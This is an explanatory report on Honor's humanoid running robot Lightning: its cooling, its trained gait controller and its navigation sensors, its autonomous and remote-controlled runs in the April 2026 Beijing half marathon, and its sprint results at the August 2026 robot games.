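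Honor could also have used smaller parts of its phone cooling technology in Lightning, though it hasn't confirmed that the robot uses any of them. Phones use pastes and pads to conduct heat across tiny gaps, and a joint module needs the same materials between its electronics and its housing. A vapour chamber could spread heat inside the module before the coolant picks it up. The WIN2's fans are waterproof, which would help a fan blowing air through a radiator outdoors.

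The clearest transfer from Honor's phone business to its humanoid team was of staff. Yan spent several years designing the architecture of Honor's phones before he joined the team in 2025, China Youth Daily reports.

In October, Honor promised that the WIN2 phone would share technology with Lightning and listed thermal management among the technologies behind the robot's running, 凤凰网 reports. Honor didn't specify what the two products share, and the cooling announced for the phone consists of fans, with no pumped loop. The pump, the only part of Lightning's cooling system with a documented history, came from a university laboratory and its spin-off company.

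## Gait control and navigation

A running humanoid needs software for gait control and navigation. Gait control keeps the robot upright and moving by setting, many times a second, how hard each joint pushes. Navigation determines where the robot is on the course and which way it should go. These correspond roughly to what Chinese engineers call the robot's "small brain" and "big brain". In July 2026, Honor's Yan Bin listed both among the areas where his team still had work to do, China Youth Daily reports.

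The navigation software usually sends the gait controller only a desired speed and turning rate, which the controller converts into joint movements. In a remote-controlled run, a person sends much the same commands from a handset.

Honor has not published Lightning's control method, how it trained the controller, or how the robot calculates its position. On its product page, Honor claims "autonomous perception and navigation" and "an in-house high-dynamic motion system". Yang says the version that raced in August balances its whole body with an algorithm working "at the millisecond level". At the end of November, 爱范儿's *首次担任领跑员 荣耀机器人亮相2026高百接力赛总决赛* (2026) still gave only the product page's general description.

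### Staying upright at 7 m/s

A body balanced on one leg falls like an upside-down pendulum. For a leg 0.95 m long, an uncorrected lean grows about 2.7-fold every

√(0.95 m ÷ 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.31 s

That is about as long as one of Lightning's steps, if it took 3 a second. By the earlier estimate, the robot also spends well over half of each step in the air. With nothing to push against there, it can correct its speed or direction only while a foot is on the ground, so where the foot lands matters a great deal.

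Marc Raibert, who later founded Boston Dynamics, used a simple rule for this in his hopping robots of the 1980s:

x = v · T / 2 + k · (v − v_target)

Here x is how far in front of the hip the foot lands, v is the robot's speed and T is how long the foot stays on the ground. The first term places the foot so that the body passes over it without a net change in speed. For Lightning this is about 0.47 m in front of the hip. The second term corrects errors in speed. If k is 0.1 seconds and the robot is running 0.5 m/s too fast, the foot should land 5 cm further forward, which slows the body. The same rule applies to sideways motion. A modern controller may not contain this formula, but it has to produce the same effect.

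The foot is on the ground for about 136 milliseconds. A controller that updates 50 times a second, a common rate for the kind described below, can send six or seven commands in that time. The motor electronics that carry out those commands typically update at least 1,000 times a second. Yang doesn't specify whether "millisecond level" refers to the motor electronics, where it would be ordinary, or to the controller that coordinates the whole body, which would be unusually fast.

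### How engineers usually build a running controller

Most teams now train running controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation. The steps below are common practice, and Honor has not confirmed that it used them for Lightning.

Engineers start with a physics simulation of the robot that includes the mass and length of each part, the range of each joint and the limits of each motor. They then run thousands of copies at once on graphics processors. Honor's testing totaled 3,000 km, according to Caixin's digest. At 7 m/s, 4,096 simulated robots would together cover that distance in about 105 seconds of simulated time.

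A neural network controls each copy. Its inputs are the angles and speeds of the joints, the body's tilt and rotation, the previous command, and the desired speed and direction. The tilt and rotation come from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and turning. The network's output is usually a target angle for each joint. A simpler formula in the motor electronics converts each target into torque:

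τ = k_p · (q_target − q) − k_d · q̇

Here q is the joint's actual angle and q̇ its speed. The first term acts like a spring pulling the joint towards its target, and the second damps the motion. The joint doesn't have to reach the target, and the network uses the target angle mainly to set the torque. With a stiffness k_p of 500 N·m per radian, a knee needs a target about 42 degrees away from its actual angle to produce 370 N·m, the peak estimated earlier for Lightning.

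At first, the simulated robots fall over almost immediately. A reward formula scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the network to raise the score. A typical formula adds points for matching the desired speed and subtracts points for tilting, using a lot of torque, moving jerkily or falling.

The details of the formula affect whether training works at all. Suppose the reward for speed is

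exp(−(v − v_target)² / 0.25)

with speeds in metres per second. A robot running at exactly the target speed earns 1. One that is 0.5 m/s too slow earns 0.37, and one that is 2 m/s too slow earns practically nothing. A beginner with a target of 7 m/s would get no useful signal about whether it was improving, so engineers often start with a slow target and raise it as the robot gets better.

The penalty on squared torque is in effect a penalty on motor heat. It is not known whether Honor also penalised motor temperature directly, as Ségas and colleagues did with the Go2.

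A controller trained in a single simulation often fails on a real robot, because no simulation is exact. Engineers therefore vary the simulated robot's mass, motor strength and sensor delays, change the grip of the ground, and shove the robot at random. Delays are especially important for a fast runner. A 10-millisecond delay is about 7% of the time that Lightning's foot is on the ground, and the body moves 7 cm before the controller can respond. However, a controller trained on too much variation, such as ice and gravel, will tend to make the robot run cautiously on dry asphalt. A racing team can vary the conditions less because it knows the surface in advance.

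Training can also produce movements that engineers did not design. X-Humanoid's small racing robot, Tiangong Omni, takes bends with its arms held forward, its knees close to the ground and its weight very low. The company's Han Gang compared the robot's profile to a dinosaur's and said it learned the technique in simulation (Beijing News, *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？*, 2026).

### Did Honor train Lightning this way?

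Honor probably trained Lightning's running controller with reinforcement learning in simulation. It has advertised for a reinforcement learning engineer to work on humanoids and for engineers to build a simulation platform, and it had already trained a running controller for a Unitree robot. However, the advertisement shows only what work Honor wants done, and Honor's account of the Unitree experiment didn't specify how it trained the controller.

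Honor simulated Lightning's body. Li Zheng, a senior engineer at the company, told CCTV for *China-Robot Half-Marathon/Engineering* (2026) that his team had built a simulation laboratory from scratch, with data on about 1,000 materials. It can calculate the forces and heat in ten designs a day, before the team makes a mould. CCTV also reports that Honor's system went through nearly 30,000 designs in three months. That is more than 300 a day, so most must have had a much quicker and cruder check than the one Li describes. Although none of this concerns the gait directly, a team also needs a detailed model of the robot's masses and motors to train a controller.

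The term "whole-body balance control" doesn't show whether Lightning's controller was trained, either. Engineers also use "whole-body control" for an older method in which a computer uses a mathematical model of the robot to calculate the best joint torques, often every few milliseconds. This method needs no training, but a team can combine it with a trained network.

Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who trains two-legged robots, thinks Lightning's running probably relies on training in simulation. He told Scientific American that there was "no scientific advance in that aspect of the problem", and he credits the progress since 2025 to engineering and investment. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he thinks the race reflected Chinese hardware manufacturing more than new science.

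Fern's judgement is credible because he and Jonathan Hurst helped to build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran 5 km outdoors in 2021. The run took just over 53 minutes, including about six and a half minutes of resets after two falls, one caused by an overheated computer and the other by taking a turn too fast. Hurst believes this was the first time a two-legged robot used reinforcement learning to control its own running outdoors. He told Scientific American that perhaps six people in robotics appreciated it at the time, and that teams around the world now reproduce the approach at a fraction of the cost. Both men have an interest in how Cassie is remembered, and neither claims to have seen Honor's software.

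| Robot | Run | Speed | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, 2021 | outdoor 5 km | 1.6 m/s average, including resets | reinforcement learning |
| Cassie, 2022 | 100 m | 4.0 m/s average | reinforcement learning |
| Unitree humanoid, 2025 | distance not published | 4 m/s peak | trained by Honor, method not published |
| Lightning, April 2026 | half marathon | 6.97 m/s average | probably reinforcement learning |
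| Unitree H1, by April 2026 | tests | 10 m/s peak | not stated |

Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) reports a speed for the H1 that is three times the 3.3 m/s a reseller lists for the standard model. New control software may explain part of the increase, but the article gives the racing robot's mass as 47 to 62 kg, so Unitree may have changed the hardware too. Either way, at least one other robot's gait could reach Lightning's race pace. Yanran Ding, the Michigan roboticist, thinks that running for so long is the harder achievement and that cooling is the main obstacle to it.

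### Sensors on the April robot

Hesai (2026) states that in April Lightning used its JT128, a lidar that scans in all directions, and Gasgoo names the same model. CHC Navigation, a satellite-positioning company, states in *Precision at Every Step* (2026) that the winning robot carried its StellaX chip and used its PointX correction service. Both suppliers were promoting their products, and Honor has not published a sensor list that could confirm their claims. But the claims are compatible, since outdoor robots often use lidar and satellite positioning together.

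The evidence for cameras is weaker. Gasgoo reports that Orbbec, a 3D camera maker, said its Gemini 330 series was used on Yuanqizai, the humanoid that Honor showed in Barcelona. Lightning may also have carried cameras in April, but none of its known suppliers has named one. 日照新闻网's *速腾聚创助力荣耀机器人三破人类世界纪录* (2026) reports that the August robot used lidar from RoboSense, a competitor of Hesai, so the lidar may have changed after the race.

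Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to a few metres, which is not enough to keep a robot in its lane. The correction service uses a fixed station whose exact position is known. The station measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts a correction, which nearby receivers apply to their own readings. This technique, called real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), can reduce the error to a few centimetres. CHC Navigation has more than 10,000 such stations and sends corrections over the internet or by satellite. The company doesn't specify which method Lightning used.

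Satellite positioning works well under an open sky but poorly beside tall buildings or under trees. Lidar has nearly the opposite weakness, because it measures nearby objects and a wide, empty road has few of them. The course ran along city streets and finished in a park, so each sensor could help where the other was less reliable.

Software combines the readings. CHC Navigation names the extended Kalman filter as a common method, though it doesn't identify Lightning's. Such a filter predicts the robot's position from its last position and movement, then shifts the prediction towards each new measurement:

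new position = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

Here σ_p and σ_m are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain by 10 cm and an RTK reading by 2 cm, K is 0.96 and the filter moves its estimate nearly all the way to the reading. If trees make the reading uncertain by 3 m, K drops to about 0.001 and the reading barely changes the estimate. A bad reading is dangerous when the receiver reports it as precise, because the filter then moves the estimated position to the wrong place and the robot steers to correct an error that doesn't exist.

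Several other robots in the race used a positioning module from the startup Manifold. Its chief executive, Qin Youming, told CCTV that the device's error is only tens of centimetres after a kilometre in a tunnel without satellite signals. If the error grew by 30 cm every kilometre, it would exceed 6 m by the end of a half marathon, so a robot running that far needs satellite readings or a map to correct it.

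### The map

The autonomous robots followed a route already stored in memory, Fern told Scientific American. He compared this to a car keeping to its lane. Honor hasn't described how it mapped the course. A typical team would carry or drive a lidar and satellite receiver along the route, combine the scans into a three-dimensional map, and draw the line for the robot to follow. During the race, the robot would match each new scan to the map to find its position.

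X-Humanoid used this method indoors at the August games. Han told Beijing News that the robots had a three-dimensional map of the stadium, made before the event, and used a lidar on the head to locate themselves on the map to within centimetres. A year earlier, most autonomous robots at the games had used cameras to follow the white lines on the track, and many drifted out of their lanes when conditions changed. A map is more useful on a road course, where markings are even less consistent.

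More than 70 teams also practised on the real course in a full-distance rehearsal on the night of 11 April, which Beijing Municipal Government describes as a test of route navigation, scheduling, equipment and emergency response. The government's article doesn't list Honor among them. A night run would still have tested lidar properly, because lidar supplies its own light, but cameras would have faced very different conditions from those of a daytime race.

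### Bends and slopes

Bernstein Research analysts counted about 20 turns on the course, according to ForkLog's *Humanoid Robot Sets New Half-Marathon World Record* (2026), and the Beijing Municipal Government reported more than ten types of terrain. ForkLog wrongly describes the winning robot as remote-controlled, but that error is not in the passage it quotes from the analysts.

A runner in a bend has to lean inwards, at an angle θ that depends on speed v and the radius r of the bend:

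tan θ = v² / (r · g)

The same number is the grip that the feet need, as a fraction of the robot's weight. At Lightning's average speed of 6.97 m/s, the requirements rise quickly as the bend gets tighter:

| Radius of bend | Lean | Grip needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 9° | 0.17 |
| 20 m | 14° | 0.25 |
| 10 m | 26° | 0.50 |
| 5 m | 45° | 0.99 |

Rubber on dry asphalt can provide a friction coefficient of 0.5 with some margin, but hardly 0.99. Leaning through the 10 m bend also makes the legs push about 12% harder than on a straight, which raises the heat in the knees by about 24% throughout the bend.

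Slowing down is the easiest solution. At 4 m/s, the 10 m bend needs a lean of only 9 degrees. If the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s², it has to start braking about 11 m before the bend. The navigation software can get the bend's position from a map, but a robot that relies only on its sensors has to detect the bend from at least that far away. Slowing to 4 m/s for a right-angle bend and speeding up again would add about 2.5 seconds, or 50 seconds for 20 such bends. Many of the bends on the course were probably gentler. Honor has not published Lightning's speed in the bends.

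When a robot taking 2.3 m steps runs from flat ground onto a ramp that rises 3 cm per metre, its first foot to land on the ramp may meet the ground up to 7 cm higher than expected. A controller trained on simulated slopes can use the early contact and the change in joint movement to adjust, without lidar data. Climbing the same ramp at full speed would take a 60 kg robot about 120 W more than running on the flat, a large addition to De's estimate of 400 W for the whole robot.

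### Steering errors at high speed

*机器人的比拼，为什么眼睛成了“第一战场”？* (An Fujian 安富建, 2026) gives typical sensor rates of 10 to 15 readings a second for lidar and 20 to 30 for colour cameras. At 6.97 m/s, a robot travels 46 to 70 cm between lidar scans and 23 to 35 cm between camera images. The robot also moves during a slow lidar scan, which distorts the result, so the software has to use the IMU to estimate that movement and correct for it.

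The robot then needs time to react. Suppose that measuring, calculating and waiting for the next foot to land take half a second in total. The turn itself also needs more room at high speed. If a robot can accelerate sideways at a certain rate a, the tightest curve that it can run has a radius of

r = v² / a

so the distance needed to correct a given error in heading grows with the square of the speed. The following table compares Lightning with Tiangong Ultra, the 2025 winner, assuming that both could accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² and had 1 m of free space beside them.

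| | Tiangong Ultra, 2.19 m/s | Lightning, 6.97 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between lidar scans, at 10 a second | 0.22 m | 0.70 m |
| Distance covered in half a second | 1.1 m | 3.5 m |
| Tightest curve | 2.4 m radius | 24 m radius |
| Time to cross the free space when heading 5° off course | 5.2 s | 1.6 s |

Lightning ran about three times as fast, so it had a third of the time to correct a mistake and needed ten times the distance to turn. It could still recover from a 5-degree heading error, which would make it drift about 30 cm in half a second and take another 2 m to straighten out. With a 15-degree error, it would drift 90 cm in the same time and couldn't straighten out within the free space. Lightning ran out of room at least once during the race, when it hit a barricade.

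### Autonomous and remote-controlled running

Gasgoo reports that Honor entered both autonomous and remote-controlled versions of Lightning. The two versions differ mainly in navigation. No person could balance a running robot by remote control, because each foot is on the ground for less time than a human takes to react. The remote-controlled version therefore needs an automatic gait controller too, and the operator only chooses its speed and direction.

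An autonomous robot has to carry the sensors and computers needed to find its position, and its team has to prepare a map. A remote-controlled robot can do without much of this, which saves some weight and power. It needs a reliable radio link instead, and the operator has to stay close enough to watch the course. Lightning averaged 25 km/h, too fast for almost anyone to follow on foot for long, so an operator would need a vehicle or a live video feed.

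A human operator takes about a quarter of a second to react, during which Lightning moves 1.7 m, and a video link adds delay. But a person can recognise a fallen robot, a loose barrier or a misplaced cone without preparation. Software that follows a stored line needs a separate way to detect such obstacles and plan a path around them. Honor hasn't disclosed whether Lightning could do this in April or whether it relied on a clear course.

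The remote-controlled Lightning finished in 48:19, 2 minutes 7 seconds faster than the autonomous winner. The operator may have taken the bends faster than the navigation software, or the software may have held the robot to a lower speed for safety. The autonomous robot also lost time when it fell near the finish. Two runs are too few to measure how much autonomy slowed the robot.

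## The race of 19 April 2026

The 2026 race had about five times as many teams as the year before. Registration closed on 10 March with more than 100 teams, 26 brands and over 300 humanoids, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, puts the number of robots running at "more than 100", so many of the 300 must have been spares. Li (2026) reports that five teams came from abroad, and Ara (2026), a Catalan newspaper, names the Technical University of Munich and Paris-Saclay University among them.

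Zhang reports that 47 teams finished, a completion rate of over 45%, which implies a field of at most 104 teams. The rate rose from 30% in 2025, when six of the 20 official teams finished, but more than half the teams still failed to finish. Zhang doesn't say how many broke down, ran out of time or never started.

About 40 of the teams were autonomous. The city government put their share at 38% at registration, and the organisers put it at about 40% after the race, according to Associated Press. Caixin's automated digest gives 40% as the autonomous share of robots that finished, but this is probably a loose reading of the same figure, so the number of autonomous finishers is uncertain.

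### Lanes, starts and crews

Robots and 12,000 human runners covered the same 21.0975 km in parallel lanes. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) had announced that barriers or planted strips would separate the two groups. Each robot had to be between 75 and 180 cm tall, look human and move on two legs.

The robots started one at a time, 30 seconds apart. With 104 starters, the last robot would have left 51.5 minutes after the first. The remote-controlled Lightning started first and took 48:19, so it may have finished before some of its rivals had started. The organisers therefore ranked the robots by net time, measured from each robot's own start. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, radio chips on the robots and pressure-sensitive mats on the course recorded the times automatically.

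A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and noted battery changes, rule violations and penalties. Remote-control operators rode in vehicles and could get out only when necessary. 环球网 reported in December 2025 that the organisers would also stop people from accompanying the robots on foot. In 2025, a man had run ahead of Tiangong Ultra to guide it.

### Why 50:26 beat 48:19

Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You* found no rules published online, but Chinese newspapers had printed the scoring formula. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!*, give it as

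result = net time × coefficient + penalties

The coefficient was 1.0 for an autonomous robot and 1.2 for a remote-controlled one. The remote-controlled Lightning's 48:19 is 2,899 seconds, so before any penalties its result was

2,899 s × 1.2 ≈ 3,479 s = 57:59

The autonomous Lightning's time remained 50:26, and it won by more than seven minutes. To beat it, the remote-controlled robot would have needed a net time below 42:02, which is an average speed of about 8.4 m/s.

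The organisers chose the coefficient to encourage teams to build autonomous robots. It added 9 minutes 40 seconds to the time of an Honor robot that had been only 2 minutes 7 seconds faster. Honor could anticipate this, because 环球网 had reported a provisional coefficient of 1.2 almost four months before the race. Entering both kinds of robot gave the company a chance at both the title and the fastest time.

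| Runner | Control | Net time | Average speed (calculated) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, Monkey King team | autonomous | 50:26 | 6.97 m/s | 1st |
| Second Honor robot | autonomous | about 51 min | 6.9 m/s | 2nd |
| Third Honor robot | autonomous | about 53 min | 6.6 m/s | 3rd |
| Lightning, Jueying Chitu team | remote | 48:19 | 7.28 m/s | 57:59 after weighting |
| Jacob Kiplimo, Lisbon, March 2026 | human | 57:20 | 6.13 m/s | human world record |
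| Zhao Haijie, Beijing, same day | human | 1:07:47 | 5.19 m/s | first man |

Honor took the first six places, according to Zhang. The remote-controlled Lightning must have placed fourth or lower, because its weighted time was slower than those of the three autonomous robots. Yuanqizai, Honor's smaller humanoid, also finished, but Zhang doesn't give its time or place.

Honor's six places are surprising because the March rules allowed an entity to enter no more than three teams with the same model. Honor had at least three autonomous robots near the front and at least two remote-controlled Lightnings. It may have entered some of them through subsidiaries or partners, or the organisers may have applied the limit separately to each category.

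Some reports, such as ForkLog's, wrongly describe the official winner as remote-controlled. The city government, Hu and colleagues, and the Associated Press all report that the winner, which finished in 50:26, was autonomous and that the remote-controlled robot was a separate machine.

The autonomous winner and the remote-controlled robot are easy to confuse because Chinese reports call both 闪电, which English reports translate as Lightning or Flash or leave as Shandian. Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, calls the autonomous winner Shandian and gives the remote-controlled robot a different name, while Ara uses Shandian for the remote-controlled one. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) correctly describes the winner as autonomous, but the photograph above the text shows a remote-controlled Lightning from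 yet another team, Pofengshandian. A reader who saw only the picture and its caption could easily think the winner was remote-controlled.

### The crash near the finish

In the final straight, a Lightning veered to the side of the road and ran into the advertising boards. Gizmodo describes a video in which the robot spins through a full turn in the air and lands in a heap. Several men in vests ran out to help, one carrying a stretcher. The commentator wondered whether the robot could get up by itself, but the men had to lift it, and once upright it ran on the spot.

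Reports disagree about which Lightning crashed near the finish. RTHK reports that the winner hit a railing metres from the line and needed help to get up. Smithsonian Magazine, citing the New York Times, also says the winner crashed. But Gizmodo identifies the robot in the video as the remote-controlled one that finished in 48:19, and points out that the video's caption is wrong. It says the autonomous robot had no such trouble. Ara also reports that the remote-controlled robot fell 100 m from the finish.

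Gizmodo and Ara are more likely to be right, because both distinguish clearly between the two machines. The robots looked almost identical and had the same name, so a reporter could easily have attributed the fall to the champion by mistake. But neither outlet explains how it identified which robot fell, and both robots may have fallen.

If only the remote-controlled robot fell, its time of 48:19 would include the time it spent on the ground, so its advantage over the autonomous winner while running was greater than 2 minutes 7 seconds. The crash would also be no evidence against Honor's navigation software, since a person was steering the robot. The cause may have been an operator mistake, a lost radio link or a broken part in the robot.

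The rules allowed some human help. Li reports that people could intervene with autonomous robots in only four situations, but doesn't list them. Operators of remote-controlled robots could leave their vehicles when necessary, which would seem to include helping a fallen robot that can't get up. The organisers accepted both Lightnings' results, so they evidently didn't consider the help grounds for disqualification.

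They probably didn't penalise it either. Hu and colleagues put the remote-controlled robot's weighted time at about 57 minutes. The coefficient alone brings it to 57:59, so even a penalty of a few seconds would have pushed it past 58 minutes, unless their figure excludes penalties. A penalty would not have affected that robot's chances of the title. But if the autonomous winner did fall, a penalty of more than about half a minute would have given first place to the second Honor robot.

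Lightning could run again after a violent fall, which is good evidence that its structure was strong. The crash is poor evidence that it could operate reliably without people nearby, since a robot that can't stand up needs someone to lift it. Honor's six top-placed robots covered a combined 127 km or so, which is roughly five hours of running at the winner's pace. One known crash in that time is good for a race, but too many for a machine working around people. A robot running at 6.97 m/s has as much kinetic energy as it would gain by falling about 2.5 m.

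### The human record

Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda set the human world record of 57:20 in Lisbon in March 2026. Lightning's winning time was 6 minutes 54 seconds (12%) shorter. Zhao Haijie, the fastest man in the Beijing race, took 17 minutes 21 seconds longer than Lightning. The robot that won in 2025 took 2:40:42.

TechNode gave the human record as 56:42, the time Kiplimo ran in Barcelona in February 2025. Many news outlets called it a world record, but World Athletics, the sport's governing body, later declined to ratify it because the car driving ahead of Kiplimo may have helped him. His slower run in Lisbon therefore counted as a new record. Lightning's time was also 6 minutes 16 seconds faster than the Barcelona time.

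The comparison is fair as a measure of speed over the distance, but less fair as a contest, because Lightning changed its battery during the race. Caixin's digest mentions "dual-battery hot-swapping", which would let a crew replace one battery while another kept the robot switched on. A human runner can drink during a race but can't replace most of the energy already used. Vehicles also accompanied every robot, whereas Kiplimo lost a record because of the effect of one car.

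### What the race proved

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, called the race "a stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American. He objects mainly to people inferring general competence from it. Someone who can run a half marathon probably also has the balance, perception and resilience to run on another road, but a robot that performs well at one task may lack such broader abilities. Brooks points out that the course was mapped in advance and that the robots had support staff and vehicles. He also thinks the race showed nothing about safety around people, and so nothing useful for any application.

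Brooks is right about the map and the support. The organisers promised each team a helper, or "butler", whose services would include mapping the course, and most teams had rehearsed on it. His comparison with human runners is weaker. He says they don't know where the track is, but people in a road race follow a marked route, and the leaders often have a vehicle ahead of them. The more important difference is that a person could run an unfamiliar route the next day without a map, which no robot in the race had to do.

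The race also supports Brooks's view that robots are nowhere near running safely among people, which he says would be "amazing". Barriers separated the robots from the human runners, so the robots never had to avoid a crowd. The crash shows why the barriers were needed, whichever Lightning robot was involved.

He goes too far in finding nothing useful in the race. Any legged robot that works hard for long periods has to shed heat and survive repeated impacts. Besides its slopes and bends, the course had manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces, according to Li. Several Honor robots completed it on the same day, which is an engineering result even though it isn't a product.

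Alan Fern, the Oregon State roboticist, agrees that the robots already had the route but still considers them autonomous "for that particular task". The results support his view. Three autonomous Honor robots finished within about two and a half minutes of one another, so the navigation worked more than once, and the autonomous winner was only about 4% slower than the robot with a human operator. Li's claim that autonomous robots had begun to see the road and decide how to run overstates their abilities, because the stored route already determined most of those decisions.

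Fern would have been more impressed by a robot that could enter an unfamiliar place, cross a crowded market and squeeze through gaps without hitting anyone. He says no robot at the event did this. A robot guide dog that Alibaba's mapping service Amap showed in the finish area, outside the race, may have come close. Li reports that it led a visually impaired man around obstacles, through narrow passages and dense crowds, and to a supply station without a preset route. This was a company's demonstration, and guiding a walker is much slower than racing, but it tested more of what Brooks and Fern care about than the half marathon did.

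The results also fit Fern's view that engineering and investment made the difference, though they don't rule out an unpublished advance in Honor's software. Progress wasn't confined to Honor, since X-Humanoid, the 2025 winner, cut its time by more than half, to about 1 hour 15 minutes. Scientific American paraphrases Fern as saying that many of the 2025 robots broke while the 2026 machines "held together". That was true of Honor's leading robots but not of the whole field, since fewer than half the teams finished.

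Jonathan Hurst, who worked with Fern on the running robot Cassie and later co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, is more enthusiastic. He sees the race as a turning point in worldwide interest in robotics, and thinks the field is now large enough for the hard work to begin in earnest. The entry list supports his point about size, with nearly five times as many teams as in 2025 and ten times as many universities. Sales have grown too. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Associated Press.

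Hurst is less convincing when he compares the robots' critics to people who complained that the first cars couldn't fly. Cars were never meant to fly, but most proposed uses of humanoids involve working near people. His own company, Agility, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse, which supports Brooks.

The race is weakest as evidence of economic value. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Fern told the New York Times that the harder question is how running ability turns into productivity and profit. The organisers say they want to move robots from running and jumping to useful work. They promised the winning team industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan, but orders offered as a prize don't show that customers wanted the robot.

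The next race will take place on 18 April 2027, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). The organisers could test Brooks's mapping objection by keeping part of the route secret until the start. His safety objection would be harder to test, because the robots would have to run among people or realistic moving obstacles, probably at much lower speeds.

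## The rebuilt robot at the August 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

Four months after the half marathon, Honor entered a rebuilt Lightning in the 100 m, 400 m and 1500 m at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held from 22 to 26 August 2026 at Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval. Lightning beat the human world record at all three distances. Tiangong Ultra, the X-Humanoid robot that had won the 2025 half marathon, recorded even faster best times in all three.

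### What Honor changed

Gao Shiming, Honor's perception lead, described the changes to the state broadcaster CCTV, and IT之家 summarised his account. Honor lengthened the legs from 0.95 m to 1.05 m, changed the proportions of thigh and shin, lightened the structure, and gave the joint modules more torque and a faster response. The stated reason for the longer legs is a longer stride. Honor hasn't explained the other changes in detail, but most make sense as remedies for problems that longer legs cause.

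The extra 10 cm makes the leg harder to swing, increasing the resistance from a weight at the foot by about 22%. Lighter parts offset some of this increase. IT之家 mentions a "topological" structure, which probably means Honor used topology optimisation, in which software removes material from areas of a part that carry little load.

A longer leg also pushes with less force for the same knee torque. With the knee bent 40 degrees and the thigh and shin of equal length, the lever arm grows from 0.16 m to 0.18 m. A knee torque of 400 N·m therefore produces a push of about 2,230 N instead of 2,460 N, so Honor needed about 10% more torque for the robot to push as hard as it did in April.

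The new proportions of thigh and shin probably matter more for swinging the leg than for pushing. For example, moving the knee from halfway down the leg to 45% of the way would make any weight at the knee 19% easier to swing, but would change the knee's lever arm by only about 1%. Honor hasn't published the proportions or said which segment it made relatively longer.

The new peak torque is also unpublished. On 24 August, the Chinese technology site 快科技 still listed 400 N·m, but it also listed the April height of 169 cm and leg length of 0.95 m, so the torque is probably out of date too. If Honor lengthened only the legs, the rebuilt robot is about 179 cm tall.

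### How much speed the longer legs add

If the step rate, the swing angle and the contact time all stay the same, speed is proportional to leg length:

6.97 m/s × 1.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 7.70 m/s

The longer legs therefore add about 0.73 m/s, or 10.5%, to the half-marathon pace. In a test before the Games, Lightning reached a peak of 14.5 m/s. That is 7.5 m/s faster than its half-marathon pace, and leg length accounts for about a tenth of the difference.

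Some of the remaining difference in speed needs no new hardware, because the April figure is an average that the robot had to sustain for 50 minutes, and Honor has never published the April robot's top speed in a short run. Still, sprinting at 14.5 m/s puts much greater demands on the joints. If the leg sweeps through the same 60 degrees, the foot is on the ground for only 0.072 seconds, about half as long as in April, and the hip has to turn nearly twice as fast.

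The table shows what the knee would need at that speed, assuming, as before, a 60 kg robot, a 40-degree knee bend and a push that follows half a sine wave.

| Steps per second | Step length | Average push | Peak knee torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 m | 4.6 times body weight | 760 N·m |
| 4 | 3.6 m | 3.5 times body weight | 570 N·m |
| 5 | 2.9 m | 2.8 times body weight | 460 N·m |
| 6 | 2.4 m | 2.3 times body weight | 380 N·m |

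The knee would need almost twice its April torque at the 3 steps a second assumed for the half marathon. Lightning must have stepped faster, pushed harder or both, which fits Gao's description of stronger and quicker joints. Counting the steps in video of the test could settle the step rate.

Humanoid robots' top speeds rose quickly in 2026. When the sprinting robot Bolt launched in February, China Daily reported a peak speed of 10 m/s, which the developers called the fastest in the world for a full-size humanoid. According to CCTV, Bolt exceeded 11 m/s in the laboratory in April, and the version entered for the August 100 m was over 1.8 m tall and weighed more than 80 kg. Its designers gave it a flexible ankle and an arched foot modelled on a human runner's. Lightning's peak speed in August was 45% higher than Bolt's in February.

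### Cameras at the hip, a sensor on the head

Gao said Lightning steered by vision alone in the 100 m. Honor added a camera at the hip, the part of the body that swings least, to keep the robot on its line. A swinging camera makes the lane markings appear to move. If the camera turns by 1 degree and the software doesn't correct for it, a marking 10 m ahead appears to shift by 17 cm.

CCTV reports that the lanes were 2.1 m wide. A robot half a metre wide running down the middle has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so an uncorrected heading error of half a degree would take it out of its lane within 100 m. At 14.5 m/s and 20 to 30 images a second, Lightning travels 48 to 73 cm between images.

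For the 400 m, Honor added a sensor on the head to keep the robot's general direction over the whole route. Gao's word for it, *leida* (雷达), can mean radar or lidar, but lidar is more likely because RoboSense supplied lidar for the August robot. A sensor high on the body can detect the walls and the far side of the track, which helps in a bend, where the lane ahead curves out of a forward-facing camera's view.

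Beijing News reported that X-Humanoid's robots relied on a map instead. The rules required full autonomy in the 400 m and 1500 m but not in the 100 m, according to IT之家's *荣耀机器人闪电 400 米跑出 40.6 秒成绩，打破该项人类世界纪录* (2026). Gao's account implies that Lightning steered itself in the 100 m anyway.

### Results

Several teams raced with the same model of robot, so both Lightning and Tiangong Ultra could fill more than one place in a race.

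| Date | Race | Lightning | Tiangong Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 22 August | 100 m, pre-competition test | 9.32 s | – |
| 22 August | 100 m, heats | 9.47 s | 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 s |
| 22 August | 400 m, heat | 40.6 s | – |
| 23 August | 400 m, final | 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 s | 38.15 s |
| 23 August | 1500 m | 2:30, round not stated | 2:21.64 in the final |
| 25 August | 100 m, second round | 8.94 s | 8.86 s |
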